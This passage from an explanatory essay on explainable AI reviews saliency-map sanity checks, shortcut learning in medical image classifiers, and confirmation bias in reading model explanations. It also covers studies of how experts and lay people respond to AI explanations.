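| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation method led people to reject the faulty model conclusively. Every type of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so those images didn't help them tell the two models apart. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

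This experiment tests the effect of knowing what to look for rather than professional expertise, since anyone can see that a text tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed. The warned group knew no more about dogs than the other group, but they had a reason to be suspicious. A radiologist might have such a reason without a warning, because she knows that hospitals mark their X-rays differently, but the study can't show whether she would think of it.

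### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about an unknown signal even if people don't notice it. They also criticised the similarity scores. In a test on simple shapes, the known-signal score was 1.000 for an ideal heat map and 0.965 for one made of pure noise, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a map is informative.

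Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a detector on explanations from 70 classifiers in each group to tell which group an explanation came from. The score is the detector's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers, where 0.5 is chance.

| Planted signal | Heat map | Influential examples | Concepts |
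|---|---|---|---|
| Small square, flat shapes | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe, flat shapes | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise, flat shapes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Small square, 3D scenes | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe, 3D scenes | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise, 3D scenes | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores were above chance. In the 3D scenes, the detector could identify a faulty classifier almost perfectly from heat maps of images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have alerted a person.

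This is good evidence that the information exists, but the signal was unknown only in a limited sense, because the detector had learned from dozens of classifiers that the researchers had already labelled as relying on that signal or not. A hospital that buys one model has no such collection and couldn't build one without first guessing the signal. The two studies are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues tested what people could notice, while Cardozo and colleagues tested what a program could extract after training on examples labelled for the signal.

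### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a model could classify the images using any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. According to DeGrave's later account, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, a loss of about half the model's advantage over guessing. The AUC of a model trained on images from a single region of Spain also fell, from 0.995 to 0.70.

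The drop showed that something was wrong, and heat maps helped the researchers find the cause. The maps often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Most lay readers would be suspicious of a highlighted letter, but they would find it harder to judge the diaphragm, which could plausibly matter in a lung disease. DeGrave and colleagues knew from published radiology research that doctors don't routinely look there for COVID-19. They also knew that a patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam affect how these parts of the body appear, which suggested why the two sources differed.

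The researchers then edited the images to test their suspicions. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised its log-odds by 6.57.

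These tests establish what the model did, but choosing the edits and recognising that the model shouldn't have responded to them required medical knowledge. Some of that knowledge was in a published review, so it didn't have to come from a radiologist who was present.

An accuracy test at a new hospital can't replace this kind of inspection. The difference in patients' positions also existed in the second dataset, so a model could use it as a shortcut and still do well there. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

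Some later work looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular shortcuts, such as sharpness and contrast. If a detector can tell positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that curators with subject knowledge can keep some shortcuts out of a dataset, though four datasets are too few to establish it. The detectors check only for shortcuts that people have already thought of.

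### Skin lesions and the words of dermatologists

Heat maps are less useful for skin images, because colour, texture and lighting can overlap or spread across the whole picture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images instead in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). They examined how five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar.

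For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They designed the training to make the generative model change only attributes that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of images without knowing which version was which. They judged which version looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

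The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs. They also reported more colours, irregular pigment networks and a blue-white veil, all of which doctors use in diagnosis. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. To check the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images made one classifier's predictions more benign and one app's predictions more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested.

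The generative model produced only pairs of pictures. Dermatologists named the differences between them, which made it possible to count those attributes across thousands of images. The dermatologists and the medical literature also provided a standard for judging which differences mattered medically. In one case, a classifier mistook a harmless lesion for a melanoma because its pigment was dark and irregular. A lay reader would not have known that this mistake was reasonable, but the dermatologists on the team said that they would have taken a biopsy too.

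Expertise did not always settle whether a signal was relevant. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions brown spots on the surrounding skin, but these spots can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk. Hair can be a clue to the lesion's location on the body. DeGrave and colleagues call the relevance of such attributes debatable, and regard only the effect of lighting and colour balance as almost certainly undesirable. They also could not tell whether darker surrounding skin in the "malignant" versions represented skin tone or poor lighting, though they considered both worrying.

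Agreement with the dermatologists also did not reliably indicate accuracy. The app that agreed with them most often about which image looked malignant was less accurate than some of the other classifiers.

The study had no lay participants for comparison, so it can't show how much of the result depended on training. Almost anyone could notice extra hair or a pink tint, but few people could identify an irregular pigment network. DeGrave and colleagues also acknowledge that classifiers may use patterns for which even dermatologists have no words. For instance, models can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for doctors.

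### Automated searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems try to find shortcuts without being given a list of possible ones. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that guesses what an image classifier relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and revises it. The agent then checks its conclusion on new pictures with and without the attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too similar, the agent starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, then found that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest.

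Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 classifiers with planted faults of 18 types, and it did significantly better with the self-checks than without them. The faults were deliberately simple, with software lowering the classifier's score whenever a chosen attribute was missing. The agent also examined models without planted faults, and found that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms and that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so its results probably understate what such a system could now do.

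Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, turned explanations of sound classifiers into words. Their software finds the moments in a recording that most affect the prediction and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for recurring themes. It keeps only themes that appear in the results from at least three of the six.

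Five classifiers were trained on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of them learned to use the accompanying sound as a shortcut. The effect was largest for liquid sounds, where recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the accompanying female speech. The explanation software clearly named three of the four shortcuts. For birdsong with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening. The fifth classifier had not learned to use the accompanying clock sound, and the software did not report a clock.

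These results are a clear advance on 2022, when people had to suspect a signal before they could test for it. But most of the evidence still comes from faults that researchers planted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, tests its method with a patch that the researchers added to the images. Such tests can't show how many natural shortcuts a system would miss, because nobody has a complete list of them.

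Finding that a model relies on a signal also doesn't establish whether the reliance is spurious. The software of Bolaños and colleagues returned "crowd noise" for ordinary applause, and 21 of the 30 recordings did have crowd-related labels. A classifier that uses crowd noise might suit someone searching an archive for concerts, but not someone who wants to detect one person clapping. YOLOv8's reliance is a concern because the model could miss people who cross the road elsewhere, and it is common knowledge that people do. A language model could also make these judgements, because it has learned a good deal about roads and crowds, but that knowledge comes from outside the classifier. Both teams tested whether their systems could find a reliance and left people to judge whether it was spurious.

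## How domain knowledge can mislead the reader

A specialist who judges whether a model relies on a sensible signal compares the explanation with what she already knows, and she can mistakenly read her own knowledge into it. Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and a heat map highlights a cloudy patch at the bottom of the right lung. A radiologist would have looked there too, so she concludes that the model recognised the infected tissue. But the map shows only a location. It would look the same if the model had responded to a monitor wire crossing the patch or to the sharpness of the image there.

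### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers measure how faithful an explanation is to the model by, for instance, altering the highlighted pixels and checking whether the prediction changes. They measure plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems, by asking people to rate it or by comparing it with an expert's markings.

If the X-ray also has a hospital tag in the corner, the model might use either the tag or the diseased tissue, and the map might mark either one.

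| The model uses | The map marks | Faithful? | The radiologist probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased tissue | Diseased tissue | Yes | Accepts a sound model |
| Tag | Diseased tissue | No | Accepts a faulty model |
| Tag | Tag | Yes | Rejects a faulty model |
| Diseased tissue | Tag | No | Rejects a sound model |

The radiologist's knowledge of lungs is correct in every row. She still makes the wrong decision whenever the map is unfaithful, and she cannot tell from the picture that it is.

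Medical papers often present plausibility as evidence that a model is interpretable. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest diseases, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. They judged that 95% at least partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality. All 100 maps came from X-rays the model had classified correctly, so the review couldn't show whether maps of its mistakes look as convincing. Clinicians gave the maps of *HybridCATNet*, a pneumonia detector, 4.6 out of 5. In 92.7% of 300 X-rays, these maps covered more than 70% of the infected area that radiologists had marked. Both results show that the maps agree with doctors, but not that they reflect how the models make their predictions.

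The review *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* warns that heat maps can look persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its result. It then recommends comparing them with experts' markings, but this measures only how plausible the maps look to experts. It also suggests testing whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly, which at least involves the model.

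In interviews for *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, one doctor found heat maps useful for checking whether the model focuses on the same area as clinicians. Another participant thought this comparison could make the maps less useful, because models don't necessarily interpret images the way doctors do.

### Filling the gap with expectations

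*Beyond Explainability*, a newsletter article on AI in radiology, gives the example of a heat map that highlights a hip joint. The model could be using the width of the joint space, the shape of the head of the thigh bone or how well the socket covers it, and the map doesn't show which. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) calls this an "interpretability gap" and argues that people fill it with what they expect, and so become too confident that the model is reliable or fair.

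Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affects all complex judgements. Human experts also explain their decisions after the fact and can be overconfident in those explanations. Rejecting explanations of models for this reason would also mean rejecting experts' explanations and relying entirely on fixed if-then rules. Oh recommends validating post-hoc explanations instead, and notes that researchers can examine the inside of a model far more systematically than they can examine a mind.

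Oh also defends explanations that simplify, arguing that scientists often use idealised models, which are useful as long as people know where they depart from the truth. This is a fair point about science, but it doesn't help the radiologist much, because she can't see where the heat map departs from the model. Oh's defence also depends on testing what an explanation suggests. A research team can spend months on that, but a doctor usually has to decide before anyone could run the test. The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because an explanation can be a good source of hypotheses and still be poor evidence about a particular patient.

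*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes how designers showed physicians a set of simple rules that approximated an AI system for adjusting ventilators. The physicians unanimously asked the designers to leave the rules out. They said the rules could give a false sense of security and could teach inexperienced users medical rules that nobody had validated.

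### Heat maps from a network with random weights

If a heat map describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a network trained to recognise photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the image, and made new maps after each stage.

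The plain gradient map changed, as it should, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from the network's last image-processing layer, which both chest X-ray models above use. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it traces the prediction back to the pixels, produced almost the same map throughout, so a person looking at it could not have told a trained network from a random one. This fits the later experiment with planted hospital tags, in which guided backpropagation gave the most similar maps for faulty and normal models.

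Integrated gradients was harder to judge. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several stages of randomisation. But randomisation almost immediately scrambled the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

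The bird survived because of the way the method works. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by the model's sensitivity to it. In a linear model, where pixel *x* has weight *w*, the contribution is proportional to

*w* × *x*

If black pixels have the value 0, their contribution is 0 whatever the weight is. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up clearly even if every weight is random. The same would happen with a pale chest on the black background of an X-ray.

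In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The networks could only guess on new images, because the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. The integrated gradients maps still showed recognisable digits, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

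"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. The outlines looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps, and sometimes highlighted features that seemed relevant to the prediction. Expertise makes it easier to mistake such outlines for evidence of how a model made its prediction, because a program that traces every outline in a scan will also trace the outline of a tumour, and a radiologist is the person most likely to notice it.

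Later studies qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. The researchers built pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the researchers saw no reason from this test to prefer the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, though one of its results depended on how the researchers randomised the weights.

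Developers still test explanation maps by randomising the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its own image classifier changed a good deal under this test, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a program that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, since new weights would produce new speckle. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a map on that kind of task, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

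### Confirmation bias in reading rules

Inherently interpretable models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, but people can still misread them. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) considers how twenty known biases might affect readers of if-then rules that software has learned from data. An analyst with a theory will tend to pick out the rules that support it and ignore the rest. Learning software often produces rules that contradict each other, so the analyst can usually find some that support the theory.

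People also choose tests that are likely to confirm their idea. In a classic experiment, participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 3, 5, 7 and hear that it fits. The real rule is any ascending sequence, so 1, 2, 9 would have been a more useful test. A radiologist who checks a pneumonia model by looking at saliency maps for more pneumonia patients makes the same mistake. She would learn more from maps for healthy lungs or maps from a network with random weights.

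Familiarity can also make a rule seem better than it is. Kliegr and colleagues compare two rules about films:

| Rule | Good ratings among matching films | Share of all films |
|---|---|---|
| English-language film released in 2006 | 80% | 10% |
| Film released in 2006 and directed by John Smith | 90% | 1% |

If the data cover 1,000 films, the first percentage is based on about 100 films and the second on about ten. The 95% interval is roughly 71% to 87% for the language rule and 60% to 98% for the director rule, so the data don't show that the director rule is better. People tend to prefer the higher percentage anyway, and even psychologists with statistical training underestimate the importance of sample size. A critic who admires the director has another reason to believe the director rule, which is based on fewer films. In a sports-betting experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe,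 people paid less attention to useful statistics when they knew the players' names. The researchers who ran it concluded that more knowledge can lower accuracy while raising confidence.

Repetition has a similar effect. Learned rules often overlap, and people find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. An analyst who rejects a weak rule may therefore be more willing to accept a similar one later.

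Some remedies are simple. In one experiment, half of the control group argued only for their own side, compared with 27.5% of those told to look for evidence both for and against a claim. Presenting results as "80 out of 100" instead of "80%" also reduces errors. Kliegr and colleagues took this evidence from general psychology and call for experiments on machine learning itself, so how much these remedies help people reading a model's rules is uncertain.

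### Neurologists and the dementia rules

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) studied what happens when learned rules contradict medical knowledge. Their software used patients' answers on two memory tests, along with age, sex and education, to separate people with mild impairment from those without. Some of its rules were bizarre, such as one that classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street.

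Pazzani and colleagues then added constraints that stopped the software from treating a wrong answer as a sign of health, or a right answer as a sign of impairment. They also required the risk to rise with age and fall with education. They ran the software 50 times with and without the constraints, testing it each time on 105 patients it hadn't seen.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraints | 90.6% |
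| Constraints that match medical knowledge | 90.7% |
| The same constraints reversed | 88.1% |

Two neurologists rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to use each of 32 sets of rules in screening. Half of the sets were learned with the constraints, which raised one neurologist's average rating from 3.25 to 5.56 and the other's from 0.25 to 2.38. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its purpose, but the second was independent. Their ratings were more closely related to the number of contradictions in a set of rules (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than to the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02).

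Pazzani and his co-authors extended the work in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), using data on dementia and on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the unconstrained rules on both, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

One can read this preference as error detection. Many different models can fit a small dataset equally well. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier search that found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 examples. Software choosing among so many will sometimes pick a condition that fits by chance, and medical knowledge is a sensible way to exclude such conditions. The accuracy figures support this reading, since the constraints didn't reduce accuracy and reversing them did. The doctors' beliefs therefore contained information about dementia,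 but because Pazzani and colleagues reversed all the constraints together, the result doesn't show that each belief was right.

The same preference can also lead experts to reject true findings. The constrained software could never learn a rule that contradicted the experts, however strong the evidence, and Pazzani and colleagues planned to relax this constraint. A doctor in 1980 would have rated the rule linking antibiotics to fewer ulcers low for the same reason the neurologists disliked the dementia rules. Experts still filter rules this way. For *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, two physicians removed learned rules with "unclear clinical interpretability" before the researchers built the model, which predicts how patients will fare after fainting. This probably removed some coincidences, but nobody can tell from the finished model whether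 it also removed rules that reflected a real effect.

The experts' ratings can't be used to tell which of the two readings is right, but comparing the model's accuracy with and without the constraint can help. If accuracy doesn't fall when the constraint is added, the surprising pattern wasn't needed. If it does fall, the pattern is in the data but may still be misleading, as the link between asthma and survival was.

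### Findings that experts did not have

In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas, so they would have had no expert knowledge to check the heat maps against.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, later searched for the features responsible. They trained a network of their own, studied its heat maps and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They found nine of these differences when they measured separate images, and five again in a further set. Men's eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels, for example, and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists,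 who had performed at chance level before and did much better afterwards.

People had drawn all 14 ideas from the maps, but nine failed at some stage. Without the measurements, the researchers could not have told which were right. Confirming the remaining five differences does not prove that the network uses them, since it could rely on others that nobody has named.

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on stained sections of the human pancreas. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to these clusters in people with diabetes, after allowing for age,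 sex and body mass index. This confirmed an association, but it is still a hypothesis that the fat cells help to cause the disease.

Chess allows a cleaner test, because strong programs can check whether a move is good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched the network's internal numbers for directions associated with particular plans, using as few numbers as possible for each. They kept only the directions that helped another AI system choose moves and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

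Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions. In one, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. After studying the examples, all four grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same ideas. The study had only four players and compared their results before and after, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

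Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn which ideas usually matter in a type of position and stop considering others, whereas AlphaZero never acquired those habits. Expertise can mislead in this way too, but the researchers chose grandmasters because they could generalise from a few examples without needing words for the new ideas, which a beginner probably couldn't do. The grandmasters' knowledge may have kept them from finding the moves themselves but helped them learn from the examples.

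### When an explanation conflicts with accepted knowledge

An expert who meets a surprising explanation should usually suspect the model or the explanation before her own field. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a well-established belief is wrong (all the figures here are invented). If it is wrong, a conflicting explanation appears 80% of the time, and if it is right, one still appears 10% of the time because models and explanation methods have faults. The probability that the belief is wrong, given a conflict, is then

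(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

That probability is too low to justify abandoning the belief, but the pattern is still worth checking. Suppose it passes a check that true findings pass 90% of the time and false ones 20%. The probability that the pattern is real rises to about 42%, and passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises it to about 77%. In a field with weaker theory, the initial probability would be higher, so fewer checks would be needed.

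Different checks reveal different faults:

| Possible fault | Check | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Alter the highlighted part of the input, or make the map again with random weights | The prediction or the map hardly changes |
| The model | Test it on data from elsewhere, and find out how staff recorded the data and treated the patients | The pattern disappears, or recording or treatment accounts for it |
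| The belief | Measure the pattern directly in new cases where rival theories predict something else | The pattern appears as the new theory predicts |

Checking the explanation first makes sense, because the other checks are pointless if the model never used the pattern. Altering an image to test this can itself confuse the model, so researchers should make a similar change elsewhere for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches in their COVID-19 study. Checking the model requires someone who knows how the data arose, and checking the belief usually requires a new study.

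A doctor can't do most of this during an appointment. Until someone has done it, she should weigh the prediction by how accurate the model has been on similar patients, otherwise rely on her own examination, and report the conflict to whoever maintains the model. The maintainers should also check some explanations that surprised nobody. If they investigate only conflicts, they will miss a model that relies on a hospital tag while its heat map marks the diseased lung.

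## Experiments with expert and lay readers

Domain knowledge can help a reader catch a model's mistakes, but it can also make a bad explanation look convincing. To find out which happens more often, researchers give explanations to people who know different amounts about a subject and record how they respond. The results are hard to compare, partly because the studies measure different outcomes.

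Some studies measure satisfaction by asking people how clear or useful an explanation is. Some measure trust, either with a questionnaire or by counting how often people follow the model's advice. Others test whether people can predict the model's output for a new case, or whether their own final decisions are right. A loan officer could like a chart of how much each factor contributed to the model's estimate, trust the bank's model and correctly predict its estimate for the next applicant, yet still lend to people who default.

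An experiment that isolates domain knowledge would have experts and lay people do the same task, with and without explanations. For the accuracy of decisions, the figure to look at is

(experts with explanations − experts without) − (lay people with explanations − lay people without)

A positive figure means that explanations help experts more. If everyone sees explanations, experts may do better simply because they know the subject.

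### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. In the first, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw a model's predictions, which were right for ten of the images and wrong for two, along with the model's confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

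With the model's help, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Added to the prediction | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right did the most harm when it was wrong. This suggests that they made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at judging it. Following it helped on average because the model was usually right. If people kept behaving the same way, they would do better with written explanations than with predictions alone for any model that was right more than about 58% of the time.

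Most of the overall gain of 6 points came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half the images were melanomas, so these figures imply that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point, even though missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake.

Lay participants were also poor judges of explanation quality, which three dermatologists rated for each explanation. When a prediction was correct but its explanation was low-quality, lay participants were 11.7 points more accurate with written text than with a heat map, so they evidently followed fluent text even when specialists rated it poorly. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary by one of the universities involved, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

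In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which covered a much wider range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the model's suggestions raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. The doctors gained most when they saw the prediction without an explanation. With written explanations, they benefited whether or not the AI was right, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient.

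The two experiments can't be compared directly, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because the tasks were so different. The doctors' low starting accuracy may also explain some of their resilience, since a bad suggestion can do much less harm to the accuracy of a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time than to that of a lay person who is right 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. Comparing the students with the doctors is fairer, but both groups have medical training and differ only in how much. Xu and colleagues still emphasise the contrast between lay people and doctors.

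The doctors were also susceptible to bad advice. In both experiments, people did worse on cases the model got wrong if they saw its suggestion before deciding for themselves. The MIT summary reports that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians, but *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from DBMI at Columbia, which was also involved, more accurately describes an effect that fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

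### Tutors and the general public

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 non-experts recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The study counted praise as effective if it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not and was right 80% of the time. Participants saw no label, the label alone, or the label with highlighted phrases, written reasons or both.

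| Participants saw | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: others | Errors when AI wrong: tutors | Errors when AI wrong: others | Errors when AI right: tutors | Errors when AI right: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
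| Label and reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and both | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Tutors followed the AI less often than the other participants did, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the tutors' average accuracy was lower (71.2% against 74.7%, *p* = 0.02). Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the AI's label, so they rejected fewer correct labels but accepted more wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, and both made people slower.

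Highlights and reasons together raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the label alone in both groups, so by the formula above, expertise made no difference to what people gained from explanations. But the tutors don't seem to have known more about this task. Without AI, they were no more accurate than the others, perhaps because everyone first completed a short training module on effective praise. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old against 39. The study is better evidence about people who consider themselves experts, who may overrule good advice, than about people who know more.

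Neither group came close to rejecting wrong labels at four times the rate of right ones, the ratio needed to improve on a model that is right 80% of the time. With the label alone, tutors rejected 34% of wrong labels and 21% of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio for the other group was 1.8.

### Specialists and the explanations they receive

Several recent studies test explanations only on specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed lesions with the help of a system that supports its melanoma diagnoses with written reasons and marked regions of the image. The published version reports an average accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only the system's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations, an improvement of 0.29 standard deviations (*p* = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did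 better and 20 did worse.

The researchers also asked the dermatologists to rate their expertise in reading magnified skin images. Among the 61 in this analysis, these ratings were almost unrelated to the gain from explanations (correlation −0.08, *p* = 0.55). All of them were specialists, so the result is only weak evidence about family doctors or patients.

By contrast, a 2023 study of physicians reading X-rays found that the least experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while experienced ones had no significant gain (Gaube and co-authors, as reported in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, 2025). A significant gain in only one group doesn't by itself prove that the groups differ, but it is plausible that less skilled people have more to gain.

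Physicians can be misled in much the same way as lay people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the advice included a supporting citation. The table shows how often physicians responded well to the advice.

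| Physician's first answer | Model's advice | Good response | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopt the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Right | Wrong | Keep own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were more willing to accept both good and bad advice when it came with a supporting citation, just as fluent text made the lay people looking at moles more willing to accept both. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and wrong answers for which a supporting source exists may be more believable anyway, so the citations probably account for only part of the difference. Even so, most of these doctors gave up a right answer they had already reached, despite their medical knowledge.

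A randomised study cited in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Training in the subject evidently gives only partial protection against a bad model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar material

Another way to study domain knowledge is to keep the people the same and change the material. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that did this with 96 English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland. Participants saw handwritten digits that a neural network had classified, some in the familiar Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, a script used in southern India. The explanation for each was three similar images from the training data. Participants could also consult a printed example of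 every digit. They rated how correct each classification was, from 1 to 5.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
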